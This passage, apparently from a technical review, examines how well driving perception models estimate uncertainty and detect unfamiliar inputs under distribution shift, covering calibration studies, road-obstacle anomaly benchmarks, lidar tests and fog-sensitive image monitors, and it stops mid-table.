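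*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images. The researchers tested image classifiers on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table shows the classifiers' calibration error across all the distorted versions of ImageNet.

| Method | Median | Upper quartile |
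|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

For every method, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit on distorted ones. Ensembles were the most robust, and five members gave most of the gain, which making a single network larger did not match. Even so, on a test that mixed DNA from known and unknown bacteria, the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the examples to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

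In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, from older ResNet-family networks to recent transformers, on two other datasets of real street scenes. IDD comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. The researchers scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes to limit the shift to appearance. Four of their models show the pattern, with both measures in percent.

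| Model | mIoU: Cityscapes / India / bad conditions | Calibration error: same order |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | 76 / 57 / 47 | 0.7 / 5.2 / 19.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82 / 66 / 61 | 0.8 / 5.3 / 20.1 |
| Segmenter | 76 / 62 / 63 | 0.8 / 4.1 / 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 81 / 62 / 59 | 1.9 / 6.5 / 21.4 |

The newer models kept much more of their accuracy in bad conditions than the old network did, but they were no better calibrated. On Cityscapes, confidence and accuracy differed by at most a point or two. In fog, snow and darkness, the gap was about 20 points, so pixels labelled with 95% confidence could be right 75% of the time. De Jorge and colleagues describe a roughly 40-fold increase in the gap, measured against the best-calibrated model on Cityscapes. Compared with its own gap on Cityscapes, each model in the table had a gap 11 to 29 times as large.

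Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful if wrong pixels get lower values than right ones. De Jorge and colleagues scored this by comparing the order in which a model's confidence would reject pixels with the ideal order, in which all the errors go first. The older networks ranked their errors better on Cityscapes, and the newer ones did better in bad conditions. (Averaged over a whole image, confidence was a worse flag for fog or another country in the more accurate models.)

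### How separate networks come to share a mistake

The members of an ensemble all train on the same images and usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of those images. If the smooth grey strip beside the road is a sidewalk in nearly every training image, labelling such strips as sidewalk lowers every member's training error. In a city where the strip is a bus lane, all the members are likely to make the same error with similar confidence.

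A simpler model shows why a small shift is worse in this respect than a large one. Fit many straight lines, each to its own noisy sample of points spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lines differ from each other at a point x by an amount proportional to

√(1 + 12(x − 0.5)²).

At the edge of the data, x = 1, the disagreement between the lines is 2. It rises by only about 30%, to 2.6, at x = 1.2, but reaches nearly 16 at x = 5. If the true curve bends sharply just past 1, all the lines miss the bend by much the same amount at 1.2, so their disagreement hardly rises there. Far from the data, the lines spread apart and the disagreement is obvious. This is only an analogy for deep ensembles, because neural networks are not straight lines and the members of an ensemble differ in their starting weights, not their training samples. But the training data constrain the members most on inputs that resemble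 those data, and subtly shifted inputs still do.

On this account, predictions that share more of a network should share more mistakes, and Ovadia and colleagues' results are consistent with that. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, dropout throughout the network lowered the upper-quartile calibration error from 0.288 to 0.174. Dropout only before the last layer, which leaves all the earlier features identical across passes, gave an error of 0.292. Landgraf and colleagues' sub-ensemble has the same limit because all its decoders use the same features.

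The ensemble members evidently do not share all their mistakes, or full ensembles would not have done so well in the same experiments. Ovadia and colleagues did not count the shared mistakes. A developer would want to know how many of the dangerous errors on a new street are shared, and average calibration error doesn't measure that.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibrating a model on familiar images takes few labelled examples. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recalibrated fixed ensembles on Cityscapes and two other datasets with 50 labelled images each, and the calibration measures had largely settled by about 25. But a correction that suits Cityscapes does not suit a snowy night. When de Jorge and colleagues fitted a single temperature on Cityscapes, calibration improved for all the model families, but the calibration error in India and in bad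 conditions stayed far above the error on Cityscapes.

They then tried to adapt the temperature to the scene. One method sorts the calibration images into 16 groups by their features, finds a temperature for each group, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest group. This helped when the calibration images included the new conditions, but made little difference with Cityscapes images alone, because none of the 16 groups resembled a foggy street.

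A second method, local temperature scaling, trains a small additional network to predict a separate temperature for every pixel from the image and the model's raw outputs. It improved calibration in bad conditions even though it was trained only on Cityscapes. For some models it worked better than a single temperature fitted on images from those conditions, and it also made errors easier to rank there. Adding images from India and bad weather to its training data improved calibration further in those settings but worsened it on Cityscapes.

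De Jorge and colleagues also prove that lowering the calibration error on each of two sets of images can raise it on the two combined, because opposite errors cancel. For example, a model might label pixels with 80% confidence, half from clear scenes and half from fog. If it gets 90% of the clear pixels and 70% of the foggy ones right, its overall accuracy is 80% and its calibration error on the combined set is zero. A model can therefore appear perfectly calibrated across mixed weather and still be overconfident in fog.

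### What larger pretrained models add

The BRAVO challenge tests how well segmentation models perform in altered street scenes. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 100 submissions. The test images include real fog, night, rain and snow, and Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops, lens flare, pasted objects or replaced road surfaces. The table's last column gives the share of wrongly labelled pixels that the threshold accepts when it is set to accept 95% of correctly labelled ones. All figures are averages over most of these image sets.

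| Model | mIoU | Calibration error | Wrong pixels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 67.4% | 30.7% | 72% |
| DeiT III, small | 44.9% | 1.7% | 54% |
| DINOv2, small | 66.5% | 2.5% | 44% |
| DINOv2, large | 75.9% | 1.7% | 38% |
| DINOv2, giant | 77.6% | 1.8% | 38% |
| DINOv2, giant, complex decoder | 78.2% | 5.0% | 64% |
| An ensemble entry | 73.9% | 52.7% | 35% |

DINOv2 is a family of networks pretrained on a very large image collection. The small DINOv2 and the small DeiT III have the same size and the same simple decoder, but DeiT III was pretrained only on ImageNet's thousand classes. The broader pretraining raised accuracy by more than 20 points and reduced the share of wrong pixels accepted from 54% to 44%. The large DINOv2 reduced that share to 38%, and the giant version barely improved on it. A model with a more complex decoder produced the most accurate labels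 in the table but accepted 64% of its wrong pixels.

DeiT III was well calibrated but wrong much of the time, so a low calibration error can accompany poor perception. The ensemble's confidences were far from its accuracy, but it ranked its errors best, and a threshold needs only the ranking. The Eindhoven team that entered the DINOv2 models could not explain why their calibration errors were so low without recalibration. De Jorge and colleagues reported a calibration error of 20 points in bad conditions, and the contrast is a reason not to generalize from either figure.

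A second track allowed training on several driving datasets, but this did not improve on the best results from Cityscapes alone. The next edition kept the real-data tracks and added one for models trained only on synthetic images, according to the host workshop's announcement, UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025).

Other studies are less favourable to large models. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, pretraining ConvNeXt on 21,000 image categories instead of 1,000 raised its mIoU in bad conditions from 58.8% to 60.6%, but also raised its calibration error from 19.0% to 20.1%. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on VIPER, a dataset of simulated street scenes, and vice versa. They compared 39 ways of sampling predictions, including dropout and flipped copies of the image. Failure detection collapsed under the shift. DINOv2 did not dominate as it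 had in BRAVO, though Smith and Ferrie had difficulty training it.

Repeated sampling sometimes improved on a plain network by double-digit percentages and sometimes did worse, depending on the dataset, network and task. Smith and Ferrie suggest that developers start with the plain network, in a setting where failures are not critical, before adopting a more elaborate method.

### How much of the image is left

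A car can ignore pixels whose classification is uncertain. A stricter uncertainty threshold leaves fewer errors but also less of the image, which is called the risk-coverage trade-off. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for three networks trained on Cityscapes. They scored each pixel by the Mahalanobis distance between its softmax output and the typical output for correctly labelled pixels of the predicted class. This method requires neither dropout nor an ensemble.

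They defined risk as 1 − IoU and set two example requirements, a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50% of the labelled pixels. For two of the networks, the table shows the risk before any rejection and the share of pixels left once the risk is down to 15%.

| Test images | DeepLab: initial risk | DeepLab: pixels kept | PSPNet: initial risk | PSPNet: pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
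| Cityscapes, held-out cities | 19% | 98.7% | 18% | 99.2% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% | 27% | 86.2% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31% | 42.7% | 41% | 0.3% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% | 53% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.2% |

In Karlsruhe, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels lowered DeepLab's risk from 25% to 15%. On BDD100K, it would have had to reject almost every pixel to reach that level, and rejecting half of them only reduced its risk from about 43% to 29%. PSPNet, the most accurate of the three networks on Cityscapes, did worse elsewhere. On several datasets its risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because it rejected more correctly classified pixels than misclassified ones. The distance score stopped distinguishing correct predictions from errors in the same places where the network made the most errors.

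Part of the measured error comes from labels and camera positions rather than the networks, because the A2D2 annotators used finer classes and some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. However, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image separately and describe the result as the method's optimal performance. A car could not pick the best threshold for each image without knowing the right answers.

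Coverage also weights all pixels equally. A distant pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide fills at most 4,000 of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes image, or 0.2%. A system could reject every one of them and still report a coverage of 99.8%. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution when a prediction is rejected.

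The 2026 conference paper on evidential networks uses conformal calibration to set its thresholds in advance. For each predicted class, the method uses labelled calibration images to find the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted pixels within a chosen target. The expected error rate then stays near that target if the calibration images and the images on the road are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have come in any order from the same source. A new city breaks this condition. In tests with street scenes from Lisbon and a general photo collection, dataset shift weakened both the filtering and the control of the error rate. The paper recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration, which requires someone to notice the shift and label images from the new conditions.

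## Unknown obstacles on the road: SegmentMeIfYouCan and related benchmarks

A mattress in the lane belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, whereas snow or a new city changes how a street looks. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

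Unknown objects on the road are the best-studied semantic shift in driving. Detecting them is usually called anomaly segmentation. A detector scores every pixel, and in this literature a higher score means a less familiar pixel.

### Three benchmarks

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, placed 37 kinds of object on streets, including a pallet, a tire and a toy car, and filmed them with a stereo camera, producing 112 sequences with 2,104 labelled frames. Nine kinds of object appear only in the test set. Their detector used no object classes. It tested whether a level or a steep surface better explained the difference between the two camera views in each small image patch. It could find obstacles 5 cm high at 20 metres. At a setting with about three false detections per frame, it marked roughly 40% of an object's area on average.

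Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, worried that a detector could score well by learning the odd objects in a public test set. They kept most of their test images secret and planned to replace one part of the benchmark every three months. They made two of the three parts by pasting animals, furniture and other foreign objects into Cityscapes photographs. The third is a relabelled selection of images from Lost and Found, without the children and bicycles that the original counted as obstacles.

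Pasting leaves traces that a detector can pick up. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended new objects into the photographs. One feature-based detector's average precision, a score explained below, fell from 79% to 42%, while a dropout-based detector's rose slightly. The feature-based detector had probably relied in part on traces of the pasting. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) reports that nobody has updated the changing part of the benchmark since August 2022.

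*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used only real photographs and kept the labels secret. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 kinds of foreign object, mostly animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland with 31 kinds of object on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and only the road area counts towards the score.

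### Counting pixels and counting objects

In the obstacle track, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and free road 39%. A detector that marks 95% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly marks 1% of the road pixels would mark 0.11% of the image correctly and 0.39% wrongly. Fewer than one in four marked pixels would belong to an obstacle, a problem that AUROC barely reflects.

The benchmarks therefore rank detectors by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the detector marks. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.3% in the obstacle track.

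The benchmarks also report FPR95, referred to below as the false alarm rate. It is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly marks as anomalous when its threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels.

Like coverage, both pixel measures favour large objects, so Chan and colleagues also count connected regions. For a true object k, let P be the union of all predicted regions that touch it and A the pixels of all other true objects. The overlap is

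sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|.

If an object has 100 pixels and the prediction covers 60 of them plus 20 pixels of road, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The object counts as found if its overlap exceeds a limit τ. A predicted region counts as false if the share of its pixels on true objects is τ or less. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false regions, the object score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

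averaged over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Scores from pixel outputs

The simplest detectors apply an image classifier's score to each pixel separately. In 2021, the softmax score had an AP of 16% in the obstacle track. Dropout reached 4% and an ensemble 1%, although ensembles had given the most robust confidence on Ovadia and colleagues' distorted images. (Chan and colleagues' detectors ran on different segmentation networks, so their comparison is not a clean one.)

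In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) tested several out-of-distribution scores on one network built on DINOv2. On Lost and Found without the known classes, the maximum logit reached an average precision (AP) of 60%, compared with 37% for softmax entropy. Both reached 43% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track.

### Training with sample outliers

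Outlier exposure is the usual name for training on sample outliers, which Zhang and colleagues tested on image classifiers. For segmentation, a method called maximized entropy adds a second term to the training loss:

(1 − λ) · E_street[−ln p_y] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/C) Σ_c ln p_c].

The first term rewards correct labels y on street pixels. The second is smallest when all C classes have equal shares on outlier pixels. With two classes, its bracket is 0.69 for shares of (0.5, 0.5) and 2.31 for (0.99, 0.01), so training penalizes confidence on the outliers. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

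The outliers usually come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, excluding images that show Cityscapes classes. Some methods paste cut-out objects into street scenes, and others use whole photographs. Training Shoeb and colleagues' network with outliers raised its AP in the obstacle track from 43% to 82%, but lowered its mIoU on ordinary street scenes by about two points.

As with image classifiers, the benefit depends on the choice of outliers. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also makes this point, but Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how to choose outliers.

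### Regions that every class rejects

A third family builds on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. It produces N pairs of a mask m_i, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a set of class probabilities p_i. The score of class k at a pixel is

q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i.

Unlike softmax shares, these class scores do not have to add up to 1. If no mask for a known class covers a pixel, all its scores can be low. The method "rejected by all" (RbA) uses this property directly:

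RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k).

If one mask covers a road pixel with a value of 0.98 and has a 97% probability of being road, q_road is 0.95 and the RbA score is about −0.74. On a sofa, only the edges of two masks might reach the pixel, giving 0.05 for road and 0.08 for car. The score is then about −0.13, which is higher and therefore more anomalous. But if the network draws a confident "car" mask around the sofa, the score is as low as for a real car.

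Outlier exposure also improved RbA in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, raising its AP in the obstacle track from 88% to 95% and lowering its false alarm rate from 3.3% to 0.08%. RbA works only with this type of network, and the backbone in this version has about 200 million parameters, which they consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Five years of rising scores

The table combines Chan and colleagues' first results with the results for later methods listed in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). All figures are percentages.

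| Method | Year | Anomaly track AP | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2021 test | 28.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximized entropy | 2021 test | 85.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| RbA | 2023 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| UNO | 2024 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 2024 | 91.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 96.6 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

In July 2026, LARAD had the highest AP on the anomaly track in this comparison, and MultiShiftSeg had the highest on the obstacle track. Most of the improvement came with outlier exposure in 2021. The remaining differences are small, and some are smaller than the disagreement between sources over RbA's obstacle-track AP, which Mu and colleagues report as 91.8% and Shoeb and colleagues as 95.1%.

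Object scores are lower. RbA had the best obstacle AP in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, but its F1 was only 57%. The best F1 was 78%, from LR, a detector that uses the Segment Anything model to outline whole objects. On Lost and Found, LR's false alarm rate was 100%, so it could catch 95% of obstacle pixels only by marking every pixel as an obstacle. This is probably because Segment Anything outlines an object only when a prompt points to it, so an object without a prompt gets no mask.

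### Small and distant obstacles

In the first tests, maximized entropy missed 177 of the 388 obstacles at τ = 0.5 and marked 158 false regions, about one for every two images. Chan and colleagues found that detectors often did not mark a single pixel of the smallest obstacles.

The standard evaluation for the obstacle track discards predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels. Without this filter, the maximized entropy method produces 758 false regions instead of 158, and its F1 falls from 54% to 30%. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter hides scattered false alarms and penalizes detectors that can find small objects.

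A sizeable object can cover only fifty pixels at a distance. An object of height h at distance Z appears f·h/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the Lost and Found camera (f = 2,300), a box 30 cm high and wide at 100 metres measures about 7 by 7 pixels and covers about 48 pixels. A car at 110 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the box at about this size.

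Some newer detectors still have trouble with small objects. On the real Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes, LARAD had an AP of 78% and a false alarm rate of 11.6%, while PixOOD, a detector trained without outliers, had an AP of 94% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's use of the surrounding layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

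Video may help, because an object visible in one frame will probably be visible in the next. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) therefore treats the task as a video problem.

### Objects that resemble a known class

Chan and colleagues grouped the anomaly track's images by object type. Maximized entropy had an AP of 92% on images with only animals and 79% on those with only vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages. Its F1 scores were 42% and 16%, respectively. This is expected if vehicles that resemble cars are closer to the training distribution than animals are.

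The outlier training may also explain why the network did better on animals, since COCO labels ten kinds of animal but no jet skis, rickshaws or carriages. The softmax score, which involves no outlier training, had a slightly higher AP on vehicles than on animals. There are only 23 vehicle images, too few to tell which explanation matters more.

Mu and colleagues describe a related weakness they call texture bias. Pasted outliers usually have unfamiliar textures, so a detector may learn to find odd surfaces and miss an ordinary trash bin standing in the lane. They made about 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Training on them raised LARAD's AP on an older set of web images from 92% to 94%. The detector still marked a carriage and, falsely, some distant mountains as anomalies.

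### False alarms on unfamiliar roads

The obstacle track includes road surfaces that are rare in Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues broke down its results by scene and added night and snowstorm images that the main ranking leaves out. The table shows the AP of two methods, maximized entropy and road inpainting. Road inpainting fills in patches of road from their surroundings and marks places where the result differs from the photograph.

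| Scene | Maximized entropy | Road inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel road | 99% | 88% |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 97% | 77% |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 77% | 21% |
| Motorway | 64% | 83% |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 43% | 29% |
| Night | 41% | 51% |
| Snowstorm | 31% | 55% |

Some of the variation may come from the size and number of obstacles in each scene, but Chan and colleagues also report that cracks and leaves can trigger false alarms. A detector can even mistake a wet or gravel surface for an anomaly, they report. A covariate shift can therefore make a semantic one harder to detect, because the road around an obstacle also has high anomaly scores.

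The effect was extreme for a detector that estimates how common each pixel's features are in Cityscapes. It marked about two false regions per image on Lost and Found, which uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, and about 34 per image in the obstacle track.

### Detectors trained only on normal scenes

In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors from fields such as industrial inspection. These detectors learn only from normal images. The test used 1,850 camera images from ten road scenes in AnoVox, a simulated benchmark with camera and lidar data (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024). About 15% of the images contained an anomaly. The table shows four of the detectors, each with one of the pretrained networks that supply its features.

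| Detector and network | AUROC for whole images | AUROC for pixels | AP for pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.99 | 68% |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.99 | 66% |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 28% |
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 0.99 | 0.89 | 9% |

A high AUROC can mean little when anomalies are rare. PaDiM, which applies a Mahalanobis score at each position in the image, had a pixel AUROC of 0.99 but an AP of only 28%. PatchCore almost always ranked images with an anomaly above normal ones but was poor at locating the object. Such a detector could warn a driver that something is wrong, but a planner needs the object's position to steer around it.

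Dinomaly, one of the two best at locating objects, tended to miss small or distant ones and sometimes produced wrong anomaly maps on curves. A smaller version was encouragingly fast, at 19 milliseconds per image, and also reached an AP of 66%. But the test covered only ten simulated scenes, so the near-perfect image scores may not carry over to real streets.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but it can return few points from an unexpected object. Nekrasov and colleagues used a 128-beam lidar to record 70 sequences with unexpected objects, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, most of which they placed on the road themselves. The objects returned fewer than 50 laser points each on average. The evaluation covers only objects with more than five points and within 50 metres. Under the braking assumptions above, a car travelling faster than about 73 km/h could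 not stop within that distance.

The tested segmentation networks often labelled the unexpected objects as known classes with high confidence. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.91 on the validation sequences, but its AP was 7%, its false alarm rate was 37%, and it found only about 18% of the objects.

These figures are for familiarity scores from a network trained on lidar data, so they do not rule out other uses of the sensor. A lidar can detect that something sticks up from the road without needing a class for it, much as Pinggera and colleagues' stereo detector did. But Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods that remove the ground and group the remaining points are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

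### How unknown the test objects are

High scores on these benchmarks could mean that detectors recognize unfamiliar objects in general, or that the test objects are no longer unfamiliar to them. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether sample outliers are still out-of-distribution once a model has trained on them. They left the pasted Fishyscapes images out of their survey because the test resembles the training method too closely. LARAD's results are consistent with that concern, with an AP of 98% on the pasted images and 78% on the real Lost and Found images, though the real objects are also smaller.

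PixOOD shows that outlier training is not essential. It had the highest AP in the survey on Lost and Found (85%) and reached 89% on the obstacle track. But its features come from DINOv2, whose pretraining data probably contains many photographs of similar objects. Even with these features, its AP on the anomaly track was 69% and its false alarm rate was 54%.

A car that stops for a mattress is safer even if its network was pretrained on thousands of images of mattresses, so broad pretraining is a sensible precaution against common debris. It gives less assurance about objects that are rare in web photographs as well as on roads, which are the ones a developer is least likely to list in advance.

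The number of test objects also limits what a perfect score could prove. If a detector found all 31 kinds of object in the obstacle track, and these were a random sample of everything that ends up on roads, it could still miss as many as 9% of all kinds. A detector with that miss rate would find all 31 about 5% of the time (0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05). The researchers chose the objects themselves rather than sampling at random, so the true miss rate could be even higher.

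The benchmarks also use the test labels to set the threshold for their object scores. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and that the usual metrics don't show this. They consider the current benchmarks saturated and call for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects and data from several sensors. Chan and colleagues warned in 2021 that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real roads.

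## Fog and rain of increasing strength: monitors that compare whole images with the training set

Fog changes nearly every pixel of a camera image, so a detector that looks for strange objects on the road has no distinct object to outline. Another kind of monitor gives the whole image one score for how closely it resembles the training images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, prefer this design partly because detectors that score each pixel raise many false alarms. Judging whether an image contains anything unusual is easier than judging each of its two million pixels.

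Weather is also convenient for testing because researchers can add artificial fog of different strengths to the same photograph and check whether the monitor raises an alarm before the perception model starts to fail.

### Fitting a density to image features

A neural network first turns the image into a grid of features, with several hundred numbers at each position. The monitor averages these over the grid, which leaves one feature vector z for the image. The 2,975 training images of Cityscapes become 2,975 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A new image should score as familiar if its point lies where the training points are dense. Three common scores estimate this density in different ways:

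- Nearest neighbours: s(x) = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖²
- Gaussian mixture: s(x) = log Σ_k π_k N(z | μ_k, Σ_k)
- Normalizing flow: s(x) = log N(g(z) | 0, I) + log |det J_g(z)|

The first score uses the squared distance to the 50th-nearest training point. If that point is far away, the region is sparse.

A Gaussian mixture describes the training points as several bell-shaped clusters, each with its own share π_k, centre μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. Suppose one feature is near 0 in sunny training images and near 10 in overcast ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A single bell curve would peak at 5, so 5 would count as the most familiar value, although no training image has a value near it. A mixture of two curves gives 5 a density more than 100,000 times lower than the density at 0 or 10.

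A normalizing flow learns a reversible function g that reshapes the cloud of training points into a standard normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The determinant of g's matrix of derivatives, J_g, corrects for stretching and squeezing along the way. Keser and colleagues build g from layers that leave half of the features unchanged and rescale and shift the other half by amounts that depend on the first:

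y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(a(x₁)) + b(x₁).

Suppose that when the first feature is 1, the second usually lies around 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The layer can learn to halve the second feature and subtract 1.5, which moves 3 to 0. The density at (1, 3) is then 0.242 · 0.399 · 0.5 = 0.048, where the factor 0.5 corrects for the halving.

All these estimates are rough because there are so few training images. With 768 features, a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has almost 300,000 parameters to estimate from 2,975 images. The choice of score can therefore matter a great deal.

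### Three strengths of fog

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of U3HS, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They tested this monitor on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the original photographs. The camera and streets stay the same, so only the fog can make the monitor flag an image.

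In fog of strength β, an object at distance d keeps a share exp(−βd) of its contrast. At 100 metres, this share is 61% for β = 0.005, 37% for 0.01 and 14% for 0.02. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 600, 300 and 150 metres for these three strengths. The table shows how well the monitor detected each strength and how accurately two networks segmented the foggy images.

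| Fog β | AUROC of monitor | FPR95 of monitor | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 84% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 45% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues do not define FPR95, but their figures show fairly clearly that it is the share of clear images that set off a false alarm when the monitor catches 95% of the foggy ones. For the three strengths combined, they report an AUROC of 0.845, the average of the three values. If clear images alone had determined the threshold, the combined FPR95 would also be the average, 45%. They report 64%, so the threshold must depend on the foggy images.

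The monitor would have to raise false alarms on 84% of clear images to catch 95% of the images with the lightest fog, a rate that drivers would not accept. Catching 95% of the images with the densest fog would cause false alarms on 7% of clear images.

The monitor's scores for clear and lightly foggy images overlap heavily, though other features might separate the same images more cleanly.

### Why average uncertainty fails

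A simpler monitor would average the perception model's pixel uncertainties and raise an alarm when the average is high. Schmidt and colleagues tried this with U3HS and Prior2Former, which both produce evidential uncertainty estimates. The table compares the AUROC of these averages with that of the Gaussian mixture, with Cityscapes as the familiar dataset throughout.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
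|---|---|---|---|
| India (IDD) | 0.998 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Germany, other cameras (A2D2) | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Fog, night, rain and snow (ACDC) | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 0.991 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, all strengths | 0.845 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Most of the averages did no better than guessing, and several did much worse. U3HS usually assigned lower uncertainty to images of Indian streets than to images of familiar German ones. Flagging images with low uncertainty instead of high would turn its AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90, but would spoil Prior2Former's result on the same images. A developer without test images from India could not know which direction to choose.

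Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons. First, both networks are designed to find small unknown objects, and their uncertainties are badly calibrated when the whole scene changes. Second, averaging discards the pattern of the uncertain pixels. If the uncertainty of a pedestrian covering 4,000 of two million pixels rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises by only 0.0016. A little more open sky or empty road, where segmentation networks usually have low uncertainty, can easily cancel that increase.

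### Does the missed fog matter?

Schmidt and colleagues reply that the monitor misses light fog because light fog is close to the training data, and that light fog does little harm. They define a corner case essentially as an OOD input, so light fog hardly counts as one, and they attribute the poor detection to the nature of the problem. This definition does not establish whether light fog is harmless. For that claim they rely on mIoU, which falls only slightly between the two lighter strengths and more steeply towards the densest.

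Schmidt and colleagues give no mIoU for clear weather, so these figures leave out the most important comparison, between light fog and no fog. The papers that introduced the networks, *Prior2Former* (2025) and *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022), report main Cityscapes results of 59.4 and 46.5. Those results cannot serve as a baseline for mIoU because they measure panoptic quality, which also requires the network to tell individual objects apart.

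The trend allows only a rough guess at clear-weather mIoU. Prior2Former lost 2.2 points and U3HS lost 2.6 when fog increased from 0.005 to 0.01. If the first 0.005 of fog lowers mIoU by about as much, clear-weather mIoU would be around 78% for Prior2Former and 61% for U3HS. But U3HS lost more per unit of fog in this step than in the next one, so its loss from the first 0.005 could be larger still.

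Schmidt and colleagues also compare the monitor's performance with the networks' accuracy and find correlations with absolute values between 0.93 and 0.99. Each correlation is calculated from only three points, so its absolute value would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Stronger fog also both lowers accuracy and makes images easier to detect, so detection and accuracy would be correlated even if, at any one strength, the monitor missed exactly the images that the network got most wrong.

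In a better test from the same paper, Schmidt and colleagues added the same fog to the Lost and Found images and measured how well the two networks still found the obstacles on the road. The table gives each network's false alarm rate on ordinary pixels, as in the obstacle benchmarks.

| Fog β | AUROC of monitor | Obstacle false alarm rate, U3HS | Obstacle false alarm rate, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
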